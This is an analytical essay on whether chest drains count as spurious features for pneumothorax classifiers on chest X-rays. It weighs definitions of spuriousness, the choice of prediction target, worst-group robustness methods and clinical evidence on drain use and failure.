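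In *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018) propose a method in which the developer uses knowledge of how the data arose to mark which mechanisms are unstable, meaning likely to differ elsewhere. The method then removes the variables that those mechanisms generate and learns a relationship that does not depend on the unstable mechanisms. A developer who marked the decision to insert a drain as unstable would have to leave out the drain.

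The pleural line is not perfectly stable either. It is harder to see on films of patients lying down, and hospitals differ in how many such films they take. Its predictive value also depends on prevalence. If only 50 of Hospital B's 1,000 films showed a pneumothorax, the share of apparent lines that were real would fall from 83% to 70%.

Some formal definitions require a feature's correlation with the label to change more than the drain's does. *Beyond Distribution Shift* calls a feature spurious if it is correlated with the label in the training data but not in the test data. In its notation, where *s* is the feature and *y* the label, *P*(*s* | *y*) in training becomes *P*(*s*) in testing. For drains, this would mean that they were equally common in test patients with and without a pneumothorax. Researchers can balance a test set to make this true, but it is unlikely to be true in a hospital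 that treats the disease. Even at Hospital B, drains are ten times as common on films with a pneumothorax as on films without one (20% against 2%).

*Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), has a looser description that fits the drain better: spurious correlations "tend to change with shifts in real-world data distributions". But its formal definition also requires the attribute to be "non-predictive" of the label, and a drain predicts pneumothorax at both hospitals.

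The answer also depends on which settings matter. Bell and Wang object that researchers rarely name them, and point out that no correlation holds in every possible setting. If a model will only ever run at Hospital A, the drainage rate at Hospital B is irrelevant, but a change in Hospital A's own policy could still affect the model.

### Relevant to which task?

Many papers say that a spurious feature is irrelevant to the "true labeling function", the rule that would give the right answer for every image. Bell and Wang argue that this rule is not in the data, because researchers judge relevance against the task they have in mind. In their example, a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, shows a person holding up a freshly caught fish and is labelled "tench", the name of the fish. Only the fish counts as relevant, because ImageNet has a class for tench and none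 for anglers. Someone who wanted to know what was happening in the picture would need the person too.

The same holds for a chest film. The drain plays no part in the rule if the task is to say whether air is visible. But it is some of the best evidence on the film for finding every patient the hospital has treated for a collapsed lung, perhaps to count them for a registry.

Papers that sort features into relevant and irrelevant often take the prediction task for granted. *Chest X-ray Image Classification* (2023) draws a causal diagram that separates features that contribute to the diagnosis from confounding features that may mislead it. The hope is that a model will diagnose from "real pathology features rather than letters or medical devices". But a technician's letter would be on the film whoever the patient was, whereas a drain is there because a doctor found something to treat. Grouping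 them together is reasonable if the question is only about visible disease, but the diagram cannot justify that choice. Similarly, Eisenstein argues that spuriousness in language cannot be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the domain.

A radiologist who sees a drain will infer that someone has already made a diagnosis, and may look more carefully for leftover air. But the radiologist should not report visible air based on the drain alone.

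### Which errors count as harm?

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), a study of ImageNet classifiers, acknowledges that spurious features are hard to define properly and that people also use context, so it focuses on when such features are harmful. It considers a spurious feature harmful if it is enough to trigger a class when the object is absent, as when a classifier labels a picture of a bird feeder "hummingbird". Lynch and colleagues use the same criterion. The drain met it in the *RadEdit* experiment, where a classifier usually still reported a pneumothorax after the team had edited out the pneumothorax and left the drain in.

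This criterion covers false alarms but not missed cases, and for drains the missed cases are usually more serious. After a false alarm on a drained, re-expanded lung, someone checks a patient whom staff are already watching. If a classifier misses an undrained pneumothorax, perhaps nobody knows the patient has one. The ImageNet equivalent would be a classifier that missed hummingbirds whenever there was no feeder in the picture. Bell and Wang's broader category of harm does include missed cases like these, because it covers correlations that hold for some groups and make a model worse for the rest.

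*Beyond Distribution Shift* uses "harmful" in another sense, based on learning. A spurious feature is harmful to a particular model if breaking the feature's link with the label in the training data would make the task harder for that model. In practice, this means the feature is easier to learn than the real signs.

The team tested the idea with pairs of small pictures, one above the other. The lower picture was the real cue, and the upper one was a spurious cue that matched the label perfectly in training. They blanked out the upper picture at test time. When the real cue was an item of clothing and the spurious cue was an easily recognised handwritten digit, accuracy fell to 51%, about the same as guessing. When the spurious cue was a photograph of an aeroplane or a car, which is harder to recognise, accuracy stayed at 99% because the network had learned the clothing instead.

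A bright tube is probably easier to learn than a faint line at the edge of the lung, so the drain is likely to be harmful in this sense to an ordinary classifier. It need not be harmful to a model trained on outlines of the air, because that training may make the real signs easier to learn. This would fit the smaller gaps of some systems trained that way.

### Deciding in advance or case by case

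Two projects from 2026 handle treatment artifacts in opposite ways. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a team at the company Goodfire trained a pneumothorax classifier on 1,152 chest X-rays from CheXpert. Half showed both a pneumothorax and a drain, and half showed neither. The classifier could therefore fit the labels equally well by detecting either one, and the team wanted to steer it toward the lung using something other than the labels.

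They split the internal activity of an image network into 12,288 features and kept the 120 that best separated films with and without a pneumothorax. For each feature, they showed a language model the five training films where the feature was strongest, with the active areas highlighted, and had it score how likely the feature was to be a spurious cue or a tube. They then penalised the classifier for relying on high-scoring features.

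The team tried two prompts. One told the language model that every pneumothorax in the training data came with a drain. It also listed chest drains, tubes and wires as spurious, and the pleural line, missing lung markings and the deep sulcus as genuine evidence. The other prompt didn't mention drains and asked for cues that were not themselves evidence of pneumothorax. With this prompt, the language model still gave one drain feature 9 out of 10 for spuriousness. But the prompt included "medical devices or hardware" among its examples of spurious cues, so the score is not an independent judgment about drains.

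The penalty worked well on the team's measure, accuracy in the worst of the four groups formed by the presence or absence of a pneumothorax and a drain. Ordinary training reached 33.3%, and training on balanced groups reached 56.0%. Several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded the balanced figure without using any drain labels to choose the features. But this measure is based on the presence target, since it counts a drained pneumothorax as positive. A model that perfectly met the undrained target would label every film of a drained pneumothorax negative and score 0% in that group.

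Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, judge case by case whether a cue is spurious. They study multiple-choice questions about medical images, which developers use to test language models that can also read pictures. They define a shortcut as a "construct-irrelevant signal" that lets a model beat chance without using the image as intended. A construct is the ability that a test should measure. They note that "a chest tube may be the target finding", so the presence of a tube does not by itself show that there is a shortcut.

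For its audit, the team collected 1,347 cases with possible clues from devices or treatment, including tubes, implants, coils and surgical hardware. A language model judged each case against the question, the answer options and the correct answer. The team told it to find no shortcut if the question asked what the device was or the text had already mentioned the treatment. A device counted as a shortcut if it gave away the correct option because the wrong options did not fit a treated patient.

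The audit confirmed 9 shortcuts, called 48 cases borderline and cleared the other 1,290 (96%). A language model, rather than clinicians, made most of the judgments, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. Even so, a rule that treated every device as spurious would have been wrong about most of these questions. For the confirmed cases, *MedQA-MM* prefers dropping the question to erasing the device, since erasing it could alter the medical content of the image.

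Unlike an exam, a classifier uses the same question for every film, so its developers don't need to judge the drain film by film. But they must first decide what the classifier is measuring before they list drains as a spurious cue. The Goodfire prompts omit this step and use "detect pneumothorax" as if it were clear enough.

### The answer for each target

Whether the drain is spurious depends on both the definition and the target.

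| Definition of a spurious feature | Presence target | Undrained target | Action target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causal: changing it would not change a reader's verdict | Spurious | Not spurious | Not spurious |
| Stability: its link with the label varies between settings | Spurious | Not spurious | Spurious |
| Relevance: it has no place in the true labelling rule | Spurious | Not spurious | Not spurious |
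| Harm: relying on it causes errors that matter | Spurious if the model misses undrained cases | Spurious if a drain raises the score | Depends on how the model uses it |
| Construct relevance: it bypasses the ability being measured | Spurious | Not spurious | Not spurious |

The column for the presence target is based on the assumption that the labels record visible air. If the labels come from ward reports, the drain may have helped produce them, and in that case it is no longer spurious under the causal and relevance definitions.

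Under the undrained target, the absence of a drain is part of the definition. A model has to recognise drains, because two films with the same amount of air need different answers if only one shows a drain. This link is very stable, since a drained film is negative at every hospital, whatever the drainage rate. But a drain should lower the score, and classifiers trained on "pneumothorax present" have often learned to raise it. Someone who prefers the undrained target therefore has even more reason to object to how those classifiers use drains.

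The action target is the hardest case because the drain is relevant to it, but the relationship between them isn't stable across hospitals. A patient whose drain is working may need nothing new, while one whose drain is blocked may need help soon. But the share of films showing a drain that call for action depends on when a hospital takes them. Most will need no response if the hospital X-rays every drained patient each morning, but many will if it X-rays them only when they get worse. Ignoring the drain therefore loses information that bears on the decision, but a model that learns how much weight to give it from one hospital's films also learns that hospital's X-ray routine.

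## Is "pneumothorax present" the wrong target?

Developers usually train pneumothorax classifiers on the presence target, which labels a film positive if it shows air around the lung, whatever treatment the patient has had. The case against this target starts from what hospitals want the classifier to do. In *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays*, Taylor, Mielke and Mongan (2018) describe a common plan to have a program check each film as soon as it leaves the X-ray machine and move likely emergencies to the front of the radiologist's queue. Films can otherwise wait a long time to be read, particularly overnight, which delays treatment. The paper cites a study of intensive care patients in which those whose pneumothorax was initially missed stayed longer and were more likely to develop a tension pneumothorax.

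With that purpose in mind, the argument runs as follows:

1. Hospitals want the tool to get patients treated sooner.
2. A patient with a drain for a pneumothorax already has a diagnosis and a treatment.
3. A correct alert about that patient's film therefore adds little.
4. So the label "pneumothorax" can be true of the patient and still fail to describe what the tool is for.

Alerts that add little can also contribute to alert fatigue. Taylor and colleagues worried that radiologists who get too many false alarms would start to ignore all alerts. If the target is the presence of a pneumothorax, an alert about a drained patient with some air left counts as a success, but the radiologist who drops other work to look at the film may see it as another false alarm. Such alerts could easily be the majority. Pedersen and colleagues found drains on 63% of the positive films in their ChestX-ray14 test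 set, so a classifier that matched those labels perfectly would send 63% of its alerts about films with drains.

Taylor and colleagues adapted their target to their purpose by using the size of the pneumothorax. Radiologists graded pneumothorax on 13,292 films as absent, trace, small, moderate or large. Moderate and large cases counted as positive, trace cases counted as negative, and the team left small ones out of training. They counted trace cases as negative mainly to give the network more negative films with a chest tube, so that it would not learn to treat the tube as a sign of pneumothorax. The team had considered both drains and urgency, but did not use the drain to decide which cases were urgent, so a moderate pneumothorax with a drain in place still counted as positive.

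### Two complaints with different remedies

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* makes two different criticisms. It calls the drain a "spurious correlate" of pneumothorax, which is a criticism of how the network reaches its answer. It also says that the model does worst on the patients who matter most, because untreated pneumothoraces are life-threatening while treated ones are usually benign. This second criticism is about which answers are useful.

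Relying on the drain as a cue and choosing the wrong target are separate problems, and fixing one does not fix the other. A classifier that responded only to air, and gave the same score whether or not a drain was visible, would not be using a spurious cue, but it would still send an alert about every drained patient with some air left. If the developer instead relabelled every film showing a drain as negative and retrained the network, alerts about drained patients would count as errors, which would address the problem with the target. But the network would still depend on the drain, now as a reason to lower the score.

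The two remedies therefore conflict, because one is meant to make the score independent of the drain, while the other can let the drain determine the answer. A developer who thinks the 2019 paper describes only one problem may apply the wrong remedy.

The paper itself proposes "schema completion", in which experts list the clinically distinct kinds of case in advance and label them in the test data. This would expose both problems, but the developer would still have to choose between the remedies. The paper also warns that such a list can go out of date when a new treatment leaves new traces in the images.

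### When accurate labels answer the wrong question

Researchers have described the same problem in other areas of medicine. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, defines "target specification bias" as a mismatch between the quantity decision makers care about and the one a developer uses instead. Correcting label errors does not remove this bias, because even accurate labels may record the wrong quantity.

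Tal's main example dates from 1995, when a team that included the computer scientist Rich Caruana tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, to help doctors decide whom to admit to hospital. Caruana's neural network did well, with an AUROC of 0.86. However, a second program, which learned readable rules from the same data, learned a rule that asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The doctors explained that they often sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care because asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, and that aggressive treatment there kept many of them alive.

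The hospital had recorded the deaths correctly, but they were deaths under the care that patients had actually received. Doctors deciding whom to admit needed to know how likely each patient was to die if everyone received the same care. A hospital that used the predictions to decide admissions would have given asthmatics low priority and withheld the treatment that had made them look low-risk.

Earlier treatment has also shaped the data in the chest drain case, but it affects the labels differently. Treatment made the asthmatic patients look less ill than they would have without it, whereas a patient with a drain can keep the label "pneumothorax" after treatment has removed most of the danger.

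Tal suggests that developers ask what their labels actually record, what they are supposed to record, and how that differs from what users want to know. In ChestX-ray14, a positive pneumothorax label records that a radiologist's report mentioned a pneumothorax without denying it, but it is supposed to record that the patient's film shows one. Users of an alert system want to know which patient someone should see next. Oakden-Rayner documented the gap between the report-based labels and the films in a visual check of several hundred images from two datasets. The share of positive ChestX-ray14 labels that were correct was mostly 10% to 30% lower than the original documentation had reported. The wrong-target argument is about the gap that would remain even if every label were correct, between what a film shows and which patient someone should see next.

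Tal separates target specification bias from proxy bias, in which the label and the target are different kinds of thing, as when a developer uses the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for how ill the patient is. Using visible air as a proxy for urgency looks more like proxy bias, which better labels can reduce. But labels for urgency have the same problem as in the pneumonia case. Whether a patient needed a drain depends on what would have happened without it, and no hospital record contains that for a patient who got one.

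### Where the three targets disagree

The six cases below show how the label can differ between the presence target (visible air), the undrained target (visible air and no drain) and the action target (a pneumothorax that needs a new clinical step).

| Patient and film | Presence | Undrained | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breathless patient with a new, large pneumothorax and no drain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
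| Small, unchanged pneumothorax that doctors have chosen to watch, no drain | Yes | Yes | No |
| Working drain with a little air left | Yes | No | No |
| Blocked drain with more air than the day before | Yes | No | Yes |
| Working drain on the right, new pneumothorax on the left | Yes | No | Yes |
| Patient lying down and getting worse, with air that the film does not show | No | No | Yes |

People who object to the presence target often want to replace it with the undrained target, since "untreated" sounds much like "needs treatment". In the table, the undrained target differs from the action target in four of the six cases. It produces an unnecessary alert for the patient whom doctors are watching and misses the blocked drain, the second pneumothorax (on the left) and the hidden air. Defining it separately for each lung would fix only the case with the second pneumothorax.

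The action target is closest to what the users want, but "a new clinical step" is ambiguous. If it means a procedure, a small pneumothorax in a comfortable patient is negative. If it includes telling the patient and arranging another X-ray, the same film is positive until someone has done those things and negative afterwards, so the label depends on what the staff already know as well as on the state of the lung.

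### Undrained patients who need only observation

*Hidden Stratification* overstates the danger of untreated pneumothoraces by describing them as life-threatening. Some are, but doctors now leave many untreated. Under the British Thoracic Society's current advice, set out in *BTS Guideline on Pleural Disease* (Evans, Gibson and Bennett, 2023), doctors can consider observation without a procedure (conservative management) for adults with a primary spontaneous pneumothorax who have few or no symptoms. "Primary" means that nobody suspects an underlying lung disease. The patient should have no significant pain or breathlessness and no sign that the body is struggling to cope.

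This advice applies "regardless of size". Size still affects whether a doctor can insert a tube safely, but it is no longer in itself a reason to insert one. Taylor and colleagues used size as a proxy for urgency in 2018, which was reasonable given the practice of the time. The guideline has since removed much of the link between size and urgency for this group of patients.

The main evidence comes from a trial in Australia and New Zealand, which Brown, Ball and colleagues reported in 2020 in *Conservative versus interventional treatment for spontaneous pneumothorax*. The researchers randomly assigned 316 patients aged 14 to 50 with a first moderate-to-large primary pneumothorax on one side, 154 to immediate treatment with a drain and 162 to observation. Doctors could still intervene in the observation group for reasons set in advance, such as persistent symptoms or unstable blood pressure.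 They did so for 25 patients, and the other 137 (84.6%) had no procedure.

Among patients with complete data, the lung had fully expanded within eight weeks in 94.4% of the observation group and 98.5% of the treated group. That comparison is uncertain because many patients had no usable eight-week result. When the team counted all the missing results as failures, the figures fell to 82.5% and 93.5%, a difference too large to meet the trial's criterion for calling observation no worse. The figure that matters for the choice of target is 84.6%, the share of the observation group who had a sizeable pneumothorax but never needed a drain, and it does not depend on the missing X-rays.

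It is less clear how far this extends to other patients. *Trends in incidence of pneumothorax in England* notes two criticisms of the trial, that it excluded a large share of potential recruits and that its participants had fairly mild symptoms. Participants were also young and had no known lung disease, unlike many of the intensive care patients whose films are in the public datasets. *Bedside to bench and back again* describes two further trials, CONSEPT for large pneumothoraces that cause symptoms and CoMiTED for those caused by injury. If either favours observation, doctors may stop placing drains for films that would justify one today, although the air on those films will look the same.

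In Brown and colleagues' observation group, the lung took a median of 30 days to expand fully, and patients had further X-rays during that time. A system built to flag undrained pneumothorax would also send a new alert for each X-ray that still showed a pneumothorax, even though the patient's doctors had already decided to wait.

### Drained patients who need help

The argument against using "pneumothorax present" as the target assumes that a patient with a drain has already been treated. The collapse that led to the drain usually has been, but the patient's condition can change.

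A tube can kink, block, slip partly out or end up in the wrong place, and the lung may then stay collapsed or collapse further. The hole in the lung may also fail to close, so air keeps leaking. Evans and colleagues say surgery is often the treatment of choice for a continuing leak. For patients not fit for surgery, they suggest considering treatment through the airways or an injection of the patient's own blood into the pleural space to seal the leak. A drain on one side does not treat a new pneumothorax on the other. The new pneumothorax is important even if the patient is already in hospital with a tube, because Evans and colleagues advise considering planned surgery for patients who have had a pneumothorax on each side.

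In *A national evaluation of intercostal chest drain removal strategies*, Veale, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) reviewed 791 admissions at 27 centres in which patients had a drain for a spontaneous pneumothorax. In 258 of them, doctors clamped the tube before removing it, to see whether the lung would stay up without it. Air built up again in 24 (9.3%). Six adverse events were linked to clamping, including one tension pneumothorax. An X-ray taken after air built up again would show both the drain and the air that had returned, and doctors would have to respond, usually by reopening the tube. A target of undrained pneumothorax would label all such films negative.

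Many later failures happen once the tube is out. Veale and colleagues found that the pneumothorax came back within 30 days in 103 of the 791 admissions (13.0%). In *Prospective Comparison of Short vs Long Chest Tube Water Seal Trial* (van Veen, Michetti and colleagues, 2026), 6.3% of one group of patients with chest injuries and 9.7% of another needed a tube again after removal. The undrained target is correct for these patients because their films show air and no tube.

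Brown and colleagues' trial allows a rough comparison of drained and undrained patients. According to the review *Comparison of Observation Alone Versus Interventional Procedures in Hemodynamically Stable Patients*, 39 of the 154 patients assigned to immediate treatment with a drain (25%) had a further intervention, while 15% of the observation group had a first one. In this trial at least, the presence of a drain would have been a poor guide to who needed a new intervention. The figures don't show that drained films are generally more urgent, because they cover the whole course of treatment rather than any single film, and the trial took only stable patients.

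### Why developers keep the presence target

Defenders of "pneumothorax present" as the target can point out that a pneumothorax is a finding on the film. Two radiologists can read the same image and compare answers without knowing the patient's history or the hospital's policy. A developer can also correct old labels by having someone reread the images.

There is good evidence that radiologists agree on clear cases of pneumothorax, but weaker evidence that they agree on faint ones. In *Chest X-Ray evaluation using GPT for tube thoracostomy or conservative care* (Günsoy, Aykut and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists separately measured the depth of air at the top of the lung on 30 films and agreed almost perfectly, scoring 0.96 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. But every film was upright and showed a confirmed pneumothorax, so they did not have to decide whether one was present. Taylor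 and colleagues cite studies in which readers found 83% to 86% of clinically significant pneumothoraces on frontal films. The same team counted trace cases, which they defined as too small to see clearly, as negative. So the label "present" depends on how small a pneumothorax the developer decides to count.

Still, it is easier to agree on whether a pneumothorax is present than on whether it needs a drain. Two doctors can agree about every fact of a case and disagree about whether to insert one, and another look at the film will not settle it. This is a good reason for datasets to record presence, but a weaker reason to send an alert whenever a pneumothorax is detected, because how easily readers agree on a finding has little to do with whether anyone needs to hear about it.

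A second defence is that nobody can tell from an image alone whether action is needed. Under the British guideline, a 25-year-old who feels well and a breathless 70-year-old with diseased lungs could have nearly identical X-rays and need different care. The facts that separate them are in the examination and the medical record. On this view, an image classifier trained on the action target has to predict something that depends on information missing from the image.

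### Asking GPT whether to insert a drain

Günsoy and colleagues partly tested this at a hospital in Van, Turkey. They gave GPT-5.2 Instant, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, X-rays of 101 adults with a confirmed spontaneous pneumothorax, each taken before any procedure. The model also received each patient's age and sex, but not their symptoms, oxygen levels or medical history. It had to name the side, estimate the depth of air at the top of the lung, and recommend either a chest drain or conservative care. The researchers compared its recommendations with what the doctors had done in the first 24 hours.

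The doctors had drained 53 patients and observed 48. GPT's recommendation matched their decision in 91 of the 101 cases (90.1%). It recommended a drain for 46 of the 53 drained patients and for 3 of the 48 observed patients, and two of those three had a drain later. All the films were taken before treatment, so the model could not have used a drain as a cue. All 101 films are also positive for the other two targets, presence and undrained pneumothorax, so even a perfect detector of either could not distinguish the patients who were drained from those who were observed.

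The doctors' decisions at this hospital closely followed the size of the pneumothorax, which may be why the result seems to contradict the claim that the image does not contain the answer. The median depth of air was 5.0 cm in the drained patients and 1.5 cm in the observed patients. At least three quarters of the drained patients had 4 cm or more, and at least three quarters of the observed patients had 2 cm or less. Draining everyone with 3 cm or more would therefore have matched the doctors' decisions in at least three quarters of each group, and probably in more. GPT's mistakes fit the same pattern. In the seven drained patients for whom it recommended conservative care, its median estimate of the depth was 2.0 cm, while the radiologist's was 4.0 cm.

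The study mainly shows that GPT could judge the size of a pneumothorax and that size predicted what these doctors did. It does not show that the 53 patients needed drains. Günsoy and colleagues acknowledge that their reference reflects local practice and is not an absolute measure of severity. At a hospital that followed the British guideline closely, the same recommendations might match the doctors' decisions much less often.

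The most serious objection to training on the action target is that the easiest source of labels is past decisions, and a model trained on them will copy doctors' habits, including habits that later evidence has overturned. Brown and colleagues' trial is an extreme example. It assigned patients to two groups at random, so the two groups' films should have been much alike, but most patients in one group got a drain and most in the other did not. If those drains were used as labels for "needed a drain", the labels would largely reflect the random assignment.

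A developer could instead ask several clinicians to read each case's full record and judge whether the film called for a new step. These labels would cost more and would still reflect current opinion. But the clinicians could apply a stated guideline and revise their answers when it changed. Labels based on patient outcomes would bring back the problem from the pneumonia case, even though they look more objective, since a patient may have done well because someone inserted a drain.

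### How the choice of labels changes the best model

The choice of target would matter less for deciding which model to use if models ranked in the same order under every plausible set of labels. In July 2026, Fytas, Selby and colleagues tested whether they do in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*. Two consultant radiologists labelled 650 chest X-rays from Cambridge University Hospitals without seeing any history, and a senior radiologist settled their disagreements. The same two separately labelled the written reports without seeing the images. The team then ranked various classifiers against each set of labels.

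The two sets of labels often disagreed. Across 12 kinds of abnormality, the reports were negative for 59% of the findings that the radiologists had marked as positive on the images, and the image labels were negative for 40% of the positive findings in the reports. The radiologists agreed with each other more when labelling reports than when labelling images, which weakens the idea that it is always easier to agree on what is visible on a film.

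The models' rankings changed too. For atelectasis (loss of air from part of the lung), the model that ranked first on the report labels ranked ninth on the image labels. For consolidation (fluid or other material filling the air spaces), the model that ranked first on the image labels ranked thirteenth on the report labels. The order barely changed for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), which is easier to recognise without the patient's history. Fytas and colleagues conclude that neither kind of label is generally better, because the image labels record what a reader can see and the report labels record an interpretation made with knowledge of the patient.

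The team had too few pneumothorax cases to include the condition in the rankings. On undrained films it may behave like pleural effusion, since air around the lung is also a fairly distinct sign. Disagreement is more likely on drained films, because a report can mention a pneumothorax that the image no longer shows. A hospital that compared two classifiers using labels from reports could then choose the one that better recognised patients who had already been treated.

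## How do the groups change when the target changes?

To check whether a pneumothorax classifier relies on drains, developers often sort the test films into four groups: pneumothorax with a drain, pneumothorax without one, a drain without a pneumothorax, and neither. They then judge the classifier by the group in which it does worst. Each group combines an attribute, here the drain, with a label that depends on the target, so changing the target changes which films fall into each group and which predictions count as mistakes.

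### The four-group scheme

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, define groups in the usual way, with one group for each combination of a label and an attribute they believe is spuriously correlated with it. In their best-known example, Waterbirds, they placed photographs of birds on new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network trained in the ordinary way classified 97.3% of the test images correctly, but only 60.0% of those in its worst group.

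Ordinary training minimises the average loss (a measure of error) over all examples. Sagawa and colleagues instead minimise the largest *L*<sub>g</sub>(θ), where *L*<sub>g</sub>(θ) is the average loss of model θ in group *g*. This was not enough by itself, because a large network can fit every training example perfectly, leaving no worst group to improve during training. When they added a strong penalty that prevented a perfect fit, accuracy in the worst Waterbirds group rose to 84.6%, compared with 21.3% for ordinary training with the same kind of penalty.

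When applied to chest films, the scheme assumes that a drain should not affect the answer. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that the developer chooses the groups using prior knowledge of which correlations are spurious. If all four groups have equal weight, half of the drained films are positive and so are half of the undrained ones, so the drain alone gives no information about the label. This is reasonable for Waterbirds, because the background doesn't change what kind of bird is in the picture. For drains, it sides with the view that the drain is a spurious cue, against the view that the prediction target is wrong.

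The scheme also gives the four groups equal weight. An error rate of 30% counts the same in each, regardless of the group's size or how serious the errors are. But missing an undrained pneumothorax is usually more serious than raising a false alarm about a patient with a drain.

### The same films under three targets

The following numbers are invented. A hospital collects 10,000 chest films, of which 500 show a pneumothorax.

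| | Drain | No drain | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pneumothorax visible | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| No pneumothorax visible | 600 | 8,900 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Of the 500 patients with a pneumothorax, 80 need a new clinical step. Of those 80, 60 have no drain and 20 have one. The share of positive films depends on the target as follows.

| Target | Positive among drained films | Positive among undrained films |
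| --- | --- | --- |
| Presence | 40% (400 of 1,000) | 1.1% (100 of 9,000) |
| Undrained | 0% (0 of 1,000) | 1.1% (100 of 9,000) |
| Action | 2% (20 of 1,000) | 0.67% (60 of 9,000) |

A drained film is 36 times as likely as an undrained one to be positive under the presence target. Switching to the undrained target reverses the cue in the same films, because a drain then rules out a positive label.

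When the target is whether the patient needs action, patients with a drain are three times as likely to be positive as those without, over all 10,000 films. This is because only patients with a pneumothorax can be positive, and most undrained films show people who don't have one. Among the 500 films with a pneumothorax, however, only 5% of the drained patients need action (20 of 400), compared with 60% of the undrained ones (60 of 100), because a drain usually means that someone has already treated the pneumothorax. A classifier that adds or subtracts a fixed amount for every drain cannot get both patterns right.

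A model trained on the undrained target can learn the rule "drain means negative", which is always correct for that target. Under the action target, the same rule misses 20 of the 80 patients who need help. The next table shows how two perfect detectors perform against the action target. One flags every visible pneumothorax, and the other flags every undrained pneumothorax.

| Scored on the action target | Perfect presence detector | Perfect undrained detector |
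| --- | --- | --- |
| Alerts | 500 | 100 |
| Patients needing action who get an alert | 80 of 80 | 60 of 80 |
| Share of alerts that call for action | 16% | 60% |
| Overall accuracy | 95.8% | 99.4% |
| Accuracy in the worst group | 61% | 0% |

The undrained detector has higher overall accuracy, but the presence detector has higher worst-group accuracy. The undrained detector's worst-group accuracy is 0% because it misses all 20 drained patients who need action, the smallest group. The presence detector does worst on the 980 drained patients who need nothing new, flagging 380 of them. It finds 20 more patients who need action than the undrained detector does, but it also raises 400 more alerts. Neither accuracy figure shows whether finding those patients justifies the extra alerts.

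### The empty group

Under the undrained target, no film can be both positive and drained. Collecting more films won't fill this group, because the target's definition excludes it. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) states the worst-group problem for "given, nonempty groups". The condition is necessary because a group's average loss is its total loss divided by its number of films, which would mean dividing by zero for an empty group.

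A developer can drop the empty group and take the worst of the other three. If those three groups have equal weight, half of the undrained films are positive and none of the drained ones are. The drain is therefore still informative after balancing, and worst-group training will encourage the model to use it. That is correct for the undrained target, but it is the opposite of what a developer wanted if they adopted the scheme to make a model ignore drains.

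The drained negatives then need the most attention, because 400 of the 1,000 show air. In the invented example, a perfect presence detector would be right on 60% of them. A hospital without drain labels would miss this problem. *Change is Hard* (2023), a study of how models perform on different subpopulations, notes that without attribute labels, worst-group accuracy reduces to worst-class accuracy, the lower of the accuracies on positive and negative cases. For the same detector, that figure would be 96%, since it is right on 9,500 of the 9,900 negatives.

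### Splitting the drained films

All four groups contain films under the action target, but the two drained groups combine patients in very different situations. Five finer groups would separate these patients.

| Drained films | Air visible | New step needed | What an error would suggest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working drain, some air left | Yes | No | An alert: the model responds to air whether or not treatment is working |
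| Failing drain | Yes | Yes | A miss: the model has learned that a drain means the problem is solved |
| Lung re-expanded, drain still in | No | No | An alert: the model takes the drain itself as a sign of pneumothorax |
| Drain for fluid, never a pneumothorax | No | No | An alert: the model reacts to any tube, whatever its purpose |
| Pneumothorax on the side without the drain | Yes | Usually | A miss: the model has not linked the drain to one side of the chest |

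Drains fail often enough to matter. *Chest Drain Size*, a review, cites a 2015 British Thoracic Society audit of 1,394 insertions in which 8.2% of drains blocked, 9.2% fell out and 2.0% never reached the pleural space. These failures look different from one another on an X-ray. *Chest radiographs of cardiac devices (Part 1)* lists kinks and wrong positions among the problems a film can show, and adds that the tube's side holes should lie inside the chest. A blocked tube may look just like a working one. The only clue may be more air than on the previous film, which a classifier given one film at a time cannot detect. If a tube has fallen out completely, the next film belongs in the undrained group.

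Misplaced tubes were also the most common complication in *Tube Thoracostomy Across Emergency Medicine, Thoracic Surgery, and Intensive Care Residents* (Şancı, Atilla and colleagues, 2026). At a Turkish university hospital between 2015 and 2018, 70 of 487 insertions (14.4%) had a complication, and nine in ten of these were misplaced tubes. The researchers identified misplaced tubes from the first X-ray after insertion or from a note that staff had to move, replace or remove the tube.

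*Chest Tube Placement in Mechanically Ventilated Trauma Patients* (Struck, Kleber and colleagues, 2022) reports much higher figures. At a trauma centre in Leipzig, 142 severely injured patients had a chest tube before their first CT scan, and 60 of them (42%) needed another one afterwards. In 45 cases the first tube was misplaced or not working properly, and in 15 there was a large pneumothorax on the other side. These patients were on ventilators and many had their tubes inserted in a hurry, so the figures would be too high for an ordinary ward. The findings also came from CT, which can show air that an X-ray misses. Four more patients had a small pneumothorax on the other side that doctors only monitored, so even in this group a pneumothorax does not always need further treatment.

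The share of drains inserted for pleural effusion varies widely between studies. It was 2.5% in *Are Chest Radiographs Routinely Indicated After Chest Tubes Placed for Non-Surgical Reasons*, 19.9% in Şancı and colleagues' study, and 48.4% for the narrow drains in the review *Failure rate and complications of small-bore, wire-guided chest drains in adult patients*. Within Şancı and colleagues' hospital, pleural effusion accounted for 40.4% of the thoracic surgeons' insertions but very few of the emergency team's.

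So "drain, no pneumothorax" may mean mostly patients drained for fluid in one dataset and mostly patients with re-expanded lungs in another. A model could do well on the first and badly on the second if, for example, it has learned to respond only to tubes that point upward, as those for air usually do. Re-expanded lungs are also the cases most likely to be labelled "pneumothorax" when labels are mined from reports, which trains the model to predict pneumothorax after it has resolved. These cases can be numerous because drains can stay in for days. Among the 200 patients in *Are Chest Radiographs Routinely Indicated*, they stayed in for an average of 5.1 days, and in one case for 43.

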